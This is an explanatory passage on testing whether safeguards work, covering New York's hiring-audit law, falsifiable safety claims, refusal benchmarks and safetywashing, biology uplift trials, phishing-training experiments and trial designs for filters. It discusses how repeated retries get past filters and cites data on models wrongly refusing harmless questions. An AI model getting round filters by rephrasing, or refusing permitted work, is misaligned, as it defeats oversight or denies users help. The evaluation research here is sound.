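New York City's Local Law 144 offers an unusual chance to see what happens after an AI safeguard becomes compulsory. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

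The auditor groups candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity, calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, and divides each share by the highest share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require an employer to abandon a tool with a low ratio. The audit therefore reduces discrimination only if employers, software makers or candidates act on the published figures.

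In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs played too small a part to count, but outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

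The city's own checks were weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

These studies measured compliance with the law, which is necessary for the audits to have an effect. They did not compare hiring before and after the law, so the audits remain untested as a mitigation. So few reports were published that any effect of publication on discrimination across the city is probably small.

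### When testing becomes harder

While a safeguard is optional, a company can get a control group by switching it on for only a random half of its users. This becomes harder as the safeguard becomes standard.

A contract template is often the first obstacle to testing a safeguard, because once a company has promised a filter to every customer, it cannot withhold the filter from some of them without their consent. When corporate buyers ask about a measure in their supplier questionnaires, that is an early sign that it is becoming standard. Certificates can then replace the questions. The notes to the *AIUC-1* episode advertise that the audit report makes about 70% of this correspondence unnecessary, which saves time but also gives buyers fewer occasions to ask for evidence.

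Once a safeguard is on an audit checklist, it is harder to remove, even for an experiment. A company that leaves it out may have to explain the gap to its auditor and perhaps its insurer. By then consultants are selling help with the requirement, and some employees' jobs depend on it.

After a measure becomes law, companies can still compare different versions of it, but they can rarely compare it with nothing, because they usually need the regulator's permission to run a test without it. New York had about a year and a half between passing its audit law and enforcing it. It could have used that time to introduce the audits in stages, starting with employers chosen at random, and to compare their hiring with that of other employers. Legislators who require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine could do the same before the requirement takes effect.

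### When copying makes sense

Requiring every company to test every safeguard would waste a great deal of money. In the example of the medicine warning, an evaluator needed 100,000 conversations in each group to rule out a weak effect. A company with 2,000 conversations a month would need more than eight years to collect enough for both groups. It would do better to copy a safeguard that a larger company has tested on similar users, provided that someone has run such a test and published the result.

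Copying can also raise weak companies to the level of better ones. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The score counts commitments, so it does not measure how much harm the company would prevent. But these commitments are feasible, because at least one competitor has already made each of them.

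Shared standards work best against hazards that do not adapt. Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical products, and a wire that passes its tests today will resist overheating about as well next year. Grigg considered the organisation a poor model for security because attackers study a standard and work around it. AI agents face both kinds of hazard. A certificate may remain a good guide to an agent's accidental errors until the developer changes the model, but its evidence about how the agent handles attacks may be out of date within weeks.

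## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Measures stay on checklists partly because of how people justify them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that no evidence can overturn a claim of the form "you need this measure to be secure". A company that wants to test whether its safeguard is a placebo therefore has to start with a claim that evidence could overturn.

### Why measures accumulate

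A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This does not refute the warning that someone will guess it, because the warning has no deadline.

Suppose a security manager calls a measure necessary, meaning that every system without it is insecure. To refute this, a critic would have to point to a secure system that lacks the measure. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, so the critic can never produce the example. The list of measures can only grow, because each newly discovered attack is a reason to add a defence, but years without an attack are no reason to drop one.

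People also slip easily from claiming that a measure is enough to claiming that everyone needs it. A random password of 40 characters is enough to defeat guessing, but every observation that supports this claim fits equally well with the claim that everyone needs such a password. Demands of this kind can add up to something impossible. Herley cites a calculation for someone who uses a different password for every account, as advised. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, that person would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi.

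Many managers say only that a measure improves security. An evaluator could test this by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't, but if the two groups fare equally well, its supporters have three replies:

- The measure is a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks.
- Attackers happened to find an easier route this time, and may come back to the one that the measure blocks.
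- The attack is too rare for the study to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would need millions of users and several years.

Each reply is sometimes correct. But if supporters accept every good result and explain away every disappointing one, their claim can't fail. Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions *C* under which measure *X* should make a visible difference:

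Outcome(with *X*, given *C*) is better than Outcome(without *X*, given *C*)

A supporter of lifeboats would then claim that when ships sink, more people survive on those that carry lifeboats. Shipwreck records could prove this wrong.

### What the argument leaves open

Herley's argument applies to claims that a measure is necessary, and to claims of better security that include no observable outcome. He notes that it does not apply to measured improvements. A company can therefore drop a filter without proving that nobody will ever need it. It only has to show that, under the conditions that matter, the filter's benefit is too small to outweigh its drawbacks.

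His remedy also needs to specify a minimum effect. Unless supporters of a filter commit to an effect of, for example, at least one percentage point, they can always claim that it "helps" by an amount too small for the latest study to detect.

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, add that saying what would refute a vague claim forces people to make it precise. They use the old joke that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which can't be refuted until someone says who counts as a true Scotsman. "This filter stops unsophisticated attackers" can't be refuted either if anyone who gets past the filter counts as sophisticated.

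People can disagree about what counts as a refutation. Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for arguing that scientific theories must be open to refutation, at first considered natural selection untestable and later changed his mind. A supporter of an AI safeguard may blame a failed test on a wrong setting or an unusual group of users. Evaluators can prevent many such disputes by getting supporters to approve the settings and the users before the test begins.

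### A template for the claim

A claim that can fail has the following form:

*For these users and this threat, the safeguard, rather than the named alternative, lowers this outcome by at least this much, within this time, at no more than this cost.*

For a classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, a developer might fill it in like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the claim | Example |
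|---|---|
| Users | Chatbot users without laboratory training |
| Threat | They try to make a virus from its genetic sequence |
| Safeguard | The classifier |
| Alternative | The same model with its safety training but no classifier |
| Outcome | Success rate at a typical task in a harmless version of this work |
| Minimum effect | A quarter lower |
| Time | Eight weeks |
| Maximum cost | One in 1,000 legitimate biology questions blocked |

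If the success rate falls by only a tenth, or if the classifier blocks one in 50 questions from biology students, the claim is false. The developer may still decide to keep the classifier, but would have to defend it with a different claim. Even if the claim is true, the classifier may not stop trained biologists, or attackers who study it and change their approach.

The claim should state how often the classifier blocks harmless questions, because a stricter classifier blocks more of them. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of refusals in biology, cites a comparison of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. It also cites work in which further training reduced wrongful refusals without making the model less safe, so the developer should not treat the present trade-off as fixed.

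The outcome is the hardest part of the claim to specify. Biological attacks are far too rare to compare their number with and without a classifier, and no ethical trial could let volunteers make a dangerous virus. Volunteers could work with a harmless virus instead, but that takes a laboratory and months of work. Most evaluators measure something much easier, such as the share of dangerous questions that a model refuses.

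### Heart drugs that improved the wrong outcome

A surrogate outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for the harm itself. It can mislead, and medicine has a famous example. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they often have extra heartbeats. According to Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden deaths.

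The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this practice. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how researchers first gave drugs to 2,309 patients and counted their extra beats with portable recorders. In 1,727 patients (75%), one of three drugs suppressed the beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, so a drug had already worked in every participant, as judged by the surrogate. The main trial then assigned them at random to an active drug or a placebo.

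Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), a difference of about 47 deaths for every 1,000 patients. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to a 1991 summary in Journal Watch. The researchers also stopped testing the third drug, moricizine, early because too many patients died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit had become unlikely, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

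Extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. The drugs backfired, in the sense used here, and the recorders could not show whether the drugs were hurting the heart in another way. A good predictor is a safe surrogate only if a treatment that changes it also changes the harm and has no other important effect on that harm.

CAST also shows that a refutation has limits. The trial covered people with few or no symptoms after a heart attack, and its researchers said they did not know whether the results applied to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the results to several heart conditions the trial had not covered.

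### Refusals and harmful answers

A refusal rate is only an indirect measure of harm. A refusal prevents harm only if the user would have received a useful answer, would have acted on it, and cannot get it elsewhere or by rephrasing the question.

Even the first of these conditions often fails. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6-Luna, alone and as part of DrugAgent, a system for scientific work. The model alone explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests, while DrugAgent refused only 8.7%. The model alone gave harmful answers to 2.7% of the requests and DrugAgent to 1.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Refusal rates alone would therefore have made DrugAgent look much more dangerous. A system can fail to help an attacker without refusing, for example by giving a vague or useless answer, so evaluators should at least count harmful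 answers, which are one step closer to the harm.

The number of harmful answers also depends on how often people ask. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a simple correction:

expected exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%). Requests involving hate or toxicity were almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. After correcting for this difference, the expected exposure is about one in 15,000 requests for hate and toxicity and one in 90,000 for self-harm. The correction assumes that real requests are as easy to recognise as the test questions, and it leaves out how serious each answer would be.

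### Safety scores that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, then compared the models' capability and safety rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

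| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting the attack | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| Biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no specific safety work, and advertise the higher score as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

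An improvement can still be worthwhile when the correlation is high. A more capable chatbot may really give fewer wrong doses, which benefits patients whatever the reason. But that improvement comes from the model, not from the warning or filter the company added at the same time. To credit the safeguard, an evaluator has to test the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of holding the model constant would last, because earlier conventions of this kind soon broke down once a benchmark became popular.

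In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and confirmed that scores on several kinds of safety benchmark correlate with capability. They also found that benchmarks of the same safety property, including refusal, often rank the models quite differently. Benchmarks that used an AI system to grade the answers tended to agree with each other even when they covered different properties. They caution that weak agreement may mean that "refusal" covers several distinct behaviours, not that the benchmarks are badly made.

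Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found evidence for this explanation in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Across 81 models, three separate tendencies predicted the results better than a single tendency to refuse: one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 questions they analysed, so a model that learned to stop reciting song lyrics and novels could gain up to 25 percentage points without becoming any safer on biology. Three other refusal tests were too easy to distinguish between the models, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%.

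Some scoring rules reward placebos. In the R-Judge benchmark, models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Before relying on a score, a buyer can ask what a system that blocks everything would score.

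Benchmarks remain useful as a quick first test. If a classifier misses half of a list of plainly dangerous questions, it is unlikely to do better against people who are trying to get past it, so the developer can reject it without a trial. A classifier that catches them all still needs a more demanding test.

### The most that a safeguard can prevent

A safeguard cannot prevent harm that would not have happened anyway. For a biology classifier, this means that its greatest possible benefit depends on how much the unprotected model helps. Suppose that the model makes novices *r* times as likely to succeed as they would be with the internet alone. A perfect classifier takes away all of this help but leaves them the internet, so it lowers their success rate by a share of:

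1 − 1/*r*

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, estimated *r* in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading AI models. The developers' safety classifiers were off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless.

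Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to conclude that AI gave no help and that a classifier would therefore have nothing to prevent. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

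If *r* is 1.42, a classifier can lower success by at most 30%, even if it is perfect. The example claim of a one-quarter reduction could then be true only if the classifier removed almost 85% of the model's help. A claim that the classifier halves the success rate could be rejected without testing it. At the top of the range for *r*, the limit is 62%, and at the bottom there is no benefit, because the AI made success less likely. A 30% cut could still matter a great deal if the harm is an epidemic.

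The trial also shows that testing the classifier on completed work would take many participants. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished that the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For the core tasks together, the pooled estimate of *r* was 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to 8.7%. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a perfect classifier lowers the rate back to 6.6%. Measuring intermediate steps would take fewer people, but those steps are also surrogates, though much closer to completed work than a refusal rate is.

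Tests on a computer are cheaper still, but they show a much larger benefit from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A developer who used that figure for *r* would conclude that a perfect classifier prevents 76% of successes, more than twice the laboratory estimate. The two studies differed in their tasks and participants, so the gap does not precisely measure how much the surrogate overstates the effect. One likely reason for the gap is that written answers are of little help to someone who has not learned to keep cells alive. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

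Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, because newer systems make fewer errors in biology and novices are getting better at using them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. This was a judgement about risk, not a new estimate of *r*. If a later model made novices three times as likely to succeed, a perfect classifier could prevent two-thirds of their successes. A classifier that was close to a placebo on mid-2025 models could then become an important protection without being changed.

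## Choosing what to compare the safeguard with

A testable claim names an alternative to compare the safeguard with, and the choice of alternative can change the conclusion. Evaluators of phishing training, for example, have compared trained employees with the same workforce a year earlier, with colleagues who never clicked, with colleagues who saw an error page and with colleagues who received a stern email. The results range from an 87% improvement to trained employees doing worse.

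In embedded training, the usual form of phishing training, an employer sends its staff imitation phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a web page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues report in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) that the US health department recommends monthly exercises to all medium-sized and large healthcare organisations.

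The early evidence on phishing training came largely from small studies. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists experiments with 36, 40, 63 and 101 participants, and all but the largest found that some form of training helped. Laboratory volunteers also have little else to do. In one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the lesson, which few people would do at work.

### Before and after training

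The largest figures come from vendors. According to KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), 33.2% of employees fall for an imitation phishing email before any training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. The company calls the fall from the starting point to the one-year figure an 87% reduction. In a press release about the same data, which cover 14.8 million users at 64,000 organisations, KnowBe4 (2026) puts the reduction after a year at 79%, which matches the fall from the 90-day figure.

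KnowBe4 mentions no control group in either account, so training may not explain the whole fall. Employees may learn to recognise the exercises without getting better at spotting real attacks. Careless organisations may abandon the programme before the year ends, which would improve the average of those that remain. The later emails may also be easier to spot. A sample of millions of users makes chance error negligible but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

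Changing the simulated phishing email can by itself produce a large apparent improvement. In the study by Ho and colleagues, 30.8% of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, but only 1.8% clicked on one about an Outlook password. Dameff and Mirian (2025) said in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a conference talk about the study, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate." An employer who sent the vacation message in January and the password message in December would record a 94% fall in the click rate even if nobody had learned anything.

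Comparing colleagues who receive the same email avoids this problem but creates another, because only people who click get the training. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email, and therefore saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked.

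People who click once may be busier or less suspicious than their colleagues and would click more often with or without a lesson, so their higher click rate doesn't show that the training doubles the risk. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues put the combined effect of a click and its lesson at between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, down from a raw gap of 10.8. It is still hard to tell how much of that effect comes from the lesson, because everyone who clicked saw a training page.

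### The trial at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, created that missing group. It randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months between January and October 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw training, either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email. In the fifth, the control group, anyone who clicked saw a "404" error page. The hospital already ran phishing exercises, so adding the control group required almost nothing extra.

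The hospital also varied the order of the emails at random within each group, and every email went to people in all five. A persuasive email therefore raised the click rate of trained and untrained employees alike. These are the results for six of the ten emails:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of the trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
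| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Over all ten emails, the average click rate was 13.76% in the control group and 12.04% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Training therefore prevented about one click for every 58 emails. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training multiplied the odds of a click by 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Embedded training at this hospital had a weak effect, but it was not a placebo in the sense used here.

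The trained groups deliberately include many people who avoided the emails and so never saw a lesson, because an employer buys a programme for the whole workforce. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of the whole programme. One reason the effect is so small is that people ignored the lessons. Between 37% and 51% of training sessions, depending on the format, lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. Employees completed only 24% of sessions.

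All employees also had to take a security course once a year, so the hospital had no control group for it. Ho and colleagues instead compared people who had just taken the course with people who had taken it long ago, assuming that its lessons fade within months, as earlier studies of quiz scores suggest. They found no significant link between the time since the course and the chance of clicking. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same result, so the effect of the annual course remains largely untested.

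### Employees who finished the lesson

Training looks much better in one comparison among employees who received the interactive version. Those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had completed none. A vendor could present this difference as the benefit of taking the lesson seriously.

But although the hospital assigned the lesson at random, employees chose whether to finish it. People who answer every question on a page they could close may also be more careful with email. Ho and colleagues argue that if this were the whole explanation, those who completed the static lesson should also have done better, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the interactive lesson took more effort and fewer people did it, so those who finished may have been a more unusual group. Ho and colleagues leave the question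 open.

An employer could test whether a workplace program helps by randomly assigning some employees a strong incentive to finish it, then comparing everyone who got the incentive with everyone who did not. Comparing employees who finish with those who don't can mislead, because the two groups may already differ in other ways. AI companies face the same problem if they compare users who read a safety notice with users who dismiss it.

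### How many people the trial needed

Before analysing any clicks, an evaluator should know whether the groups are large enough. Ho and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and accepted a 5% risk of a false positive if training had no effect. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group, with *p₀* and *p₁* as the click rates without and with training, is:

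*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [ *p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) ] / (*p₀* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false positive, and the 1.28 to the 90% statistical power. The part in square brackets is largest when the rates are close to 50%, so a fall from 50% to 45% needs the most people of any case in the range that Ho and colleagues considered. It needs about 2,090 per group, almost the same as their figure of 2,095.

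Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. To detect the 1.7-point difference with a single email, at the click rates in this trial, the hospital would have needed about 8,000 people in each group. It needed fewer because it tested each person repeatedly and could combine the four trained groups. Detecting harms much rarer than a click takes far larger samples.

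### A reminder without the lesson

An earlier trial had an even more discouraging result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they fell for an imitation email. Employees in that half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password.

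The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, though only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

Lain and colleagues also tested a short warning above suspicious emails, and it reduced clicks by almost two-thirds. This shows that the trial could detect a measure that works, which makes its result for training more credible. The size of the warning's benefit is less certain because the company put warnings only on its imitation phishing emails, never on harmless messages that looked suspicious. Employees might have stopped paying attention to the warnings after enough false alarms.

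Comparing the training with no training cannot show which part of it matters, because the training page both teaches people how to spot phishing and reminds them that phishing exists. A sham control can separate these two effects. It resembles the real measure but lacks the part that is supposed to work, like the sugar pill in a drug trial.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. They divided 4,554 employees at random into nine groups and sent everyone three imitation emails over six weeks. After entering a password, employees in one group saw a training page, those in another received a warning email the next morning, and those in the control group heard nothing. Among people who entered a password at least once, the results were:

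| | Training page | Warning email | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on all three emails | 12.6% | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| Entered a password all three times | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

People who got the training did better than those who got none on passwords, but not clearly on clicks. The warning email did about as well as training on passwords and better on clicks. Without the email group, an evaluator could easily have credited the training with a benefit that seems to come from the reminder. An employer who believes this result could send short reminders instead of training everyone.

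These percentages describe groups of only 127 to 151 people, so 0.7% is a single employee. The sham was also imperfect, because the email went to the employee's manager too and threatened compulsory training after a second failure, a threat the company enforced. Fear of the manager may have made the email more effective than a plain reminder, which would hide any real benefit of the lesson. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a reminder alone.

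### Replies from defenders of training

Some defenders of phishing training argue that the trials tested lessons people were free to ignore, and that compulsory lessons work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of successful attacks halved within six months.

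However, the companies trained everybody, and the success rate of individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so the halving could have several causes. Tóth and colleagues had already divided the staff at random into 30 groups, so leaving a few groups untrained would have provided the missing comparison. In the smaller Lain study, compulsory training did not significantly benefit people who had failed twice, but too few people failed twice to rule out a benefit.

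Some vendors instead agreed with the San Diego trial about their competitors. In *Traditional phishing training doesn’t work* (2025), Phished welcomed the findings and promoted its own email protection. In *Why Traditional Phishing Tests Fail* (2025), CyberHoot recommended its own exercises, which rely on positive reinforcement. The trial tested neither product. KnowBe4 still says that most of the improvement comes between the third and twelfth months. The San Diego trial covered part of that period and found no large effect.

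A stronger objection is that Ho and colleagues counted only clicks. Trained employees might report attacks sooner, helping the security team protect everyone else, or they might click but stop before entering a password. The 2024 Lain study gives some support to the second possibility. Ho and colleagues nevertheless advise organisations to spend their money on technical protections, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

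### Assigning users, accounts or sessions

An AI company can make the same comparisons by switching a safeguard on for only some of its users, but it first has to decide what to assign at random.

Assigning sessions is the easiest option and provides the most data, but it can be badly misleading when people retry blocked requests. Suppose that a filter blocks half of all dangerous requests at random, and that an unfiltered request always gets a dangerous answer. Half of the filtered sessions and all of the unfiltered ones end in harm, so the filter seems to halve the harm. But if the company turns the filter on for everyone, and people who want a dangerous answer try up to five times, 1 − 0.5⁵ of them, or about 97%, will get one, so the filter stops only about 3% of these people.

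Comparing a user's sessions with and without a warning can instead underestimate the warning's effect. A user who reads on Monday that a pharmacist should check the dose may remember it on Tuesday, in a session without the warning. The two kinds of session will then look alike even if the warning works.

Assigning accounts solves both problems for people who have one account, but determined attackers can open several. If the filter stops someone in one account and that person succeeds through another in the control group, the evaluator will count the harm in the control group and overstate the filter's benefit. The company can prevent this by assigning verified individuals instead of accounts, but then it has to collect identity documents, and its results may not apply to anonymous users.

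Colleagues also influence each other by sharing warnings or ways around a filter. For a workplace tool, the company may have to give a whole team the same version. This takes more people, because members of a team tend to behave alike and each adds less new information. If a team has *m* members and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

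With teams of 50 and a correlation of only 0.02, the company needs almost twice as many people.

### Removing one layer at a time

To decide which of several safeguards to keep, a company can give a random group every safeguard except one and compare the harm in that group with the harm in a group that has them all. The difference is the missing safeguard's marginal effect, meaning the harm it prevents beyond what the others already prevent. Adding safeguards one by one to an unprotected model doesn't measure this, and it overstates the contribution of whichever is added first.

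Testing a safeguard by removing it gives misleading results when another safeguard overlaps with it. Suppose a product has two filters that catch the same 90% of dangerous requests. Removing either one changes nothing, so testing them separately would make both look useless. If the company then dropped both, the share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 10% to 100%.

To avoid this mistake, the company can test all four combinations: both filters, only the first, only the second, and neither. Lain and colleagues used this kind of design in their 15-month trial, combining three settings for email warnings with two for training and two for feedback on reports. This made 12 groups and let them use the same employees in every comparison. But the number of groups grows quickly, and five safeguards that can each be on or off make 32. The company can run fewer tests by removing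 one layer, then retesting the remaining ones before removing another.

People can also compensate for a missing layer. If human reviewers know that the filter is off, they may read more carefully than usual, and the filter will look less useful than it is. The company should therefore not tell reviewers which cases come from which group.

For the most dangerous requests, companies should not remove a safeguard for real users. They can instead replay past requests through a separate copy of the system without that safeguard. This shows which answers would have got through, but not what people would have done with them.

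### Sham filters

Some people give up after any refusal, even an arbitrary one. A sham filter can measure this effect by blocking the same share of requests as the real filter, but at random. Any difference in harm between users of the two filters then comes from the real filter's ability to identify dangerous requests.

The classifier in the earlier example blocked 1,089 of 100,000 requests, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. A sham classifier that blocked 1,089 requests at random would stop about one dangerous request. The evaluator can calculate this without a trial, but a trial is useful for finding out what people do after a refusal.

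Users can easily recognise random refusals. If the model refuses to convert litres into gallons, the user will conclude that the filter is broken, and may react differently from someone who gets a plausible refusal. Random refusals are also spread over many users, whereas a real filter blocks a few users many times. The evaluator can correct for this difference in spread by matching the number of users refused as well as the number of refusals.

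The ethical problem is harder to fix. A sham filter gives people almost no protection, and it may refuse to answer someone asking about a child who has swallowed bleach. Sham filters are therefore suitable only where a missed danger and a wrongful refusal would both do little damage.

### Sham delays

Some safeguards, such as approval prompts for AI agents, slow people down. If accidents become rarer after a company adds a prompt, it may be because people read it, or only because they had ten more seconds to notice a mistake. To find out which, the company can give another group a ten-second pause instead of the prompt, with a neutral progress bar and a button that stops the agent at any time.

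In this case the sham may itself be effective. If the pause and the prompt prevent the same number of accidents, an evaluator who compares only those two groups will call the prompt a placebo, although removing it would bring the accidents back. The trial needs a third group with neither. The total benefit then splits into two parts:

(harm with neither − harm with the delay) + (harm with the delay − harm with the prompt)

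Part of the effect comes from waiting, and the rest comes from the prompt. If the prompt adds almost nothing, the company can replace it with a pause, which is less work for users. A delay may deter a person but not a program that can wait for hours, so results from ordinary users provide little evidence about automated attacks.

### Keeping the comparison fair

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations for trials that compare people with and without access to AI. It does not deal specifically with safeguards, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves studies. Much of its advice applies to safeguards all the same:

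- Keep the model version fixed for the whole trial.
- Make the interface identical except for the part under test. A warning that comes with a clearer page layout may get credit for the layout.
- Record what people in each group actually used, but base the main analysis on the group to which they were assigned. Otherwise the self-selection in the San Diego data returns.
- Hide the assignment from whoever judges the outcomes, because a grader who knows that the filter was on may see less harm.
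- Get approval from an ethics board for any deception, such as a sham, and tell participants about it afterwards.
- Plan for larger samples when testing whether safeguards depend on each other. This takes roughly four times as many people as testing a single safeguard.

The guidelines' recommendation of a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI needs more caution. This limit means that a result at least as striking would occur in fewer than one in 200 trials if there were no effect, whereas the usual limit is one in 20. Under the stricter rule, the San Diego trial would have needed about 3,330 people per group, rather than 2,095, to detect a five-point difference. The guidelines allow a looser limit for large trials whose plans are made public in advance.

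A strict limit protects companies from paying for safeguards that only seem to work. But with the same number of participants, it also makes the evaluator more likely to miss a safeguard that works, and a company that then switches it off will expose its users to harm. The effect size and its confidence interval, which the guidelines also call for, are therefore a better basis for the decision than whether the result passes either limit.

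## Testing safeguards that depend on people

Approval prompts for AI agents, reminders that a chatbot is not human, and labels on AI-generated content all depend on how people respond to them, so evaluators have to test people's responses as well as the software.

### A seeded test of approval prompts

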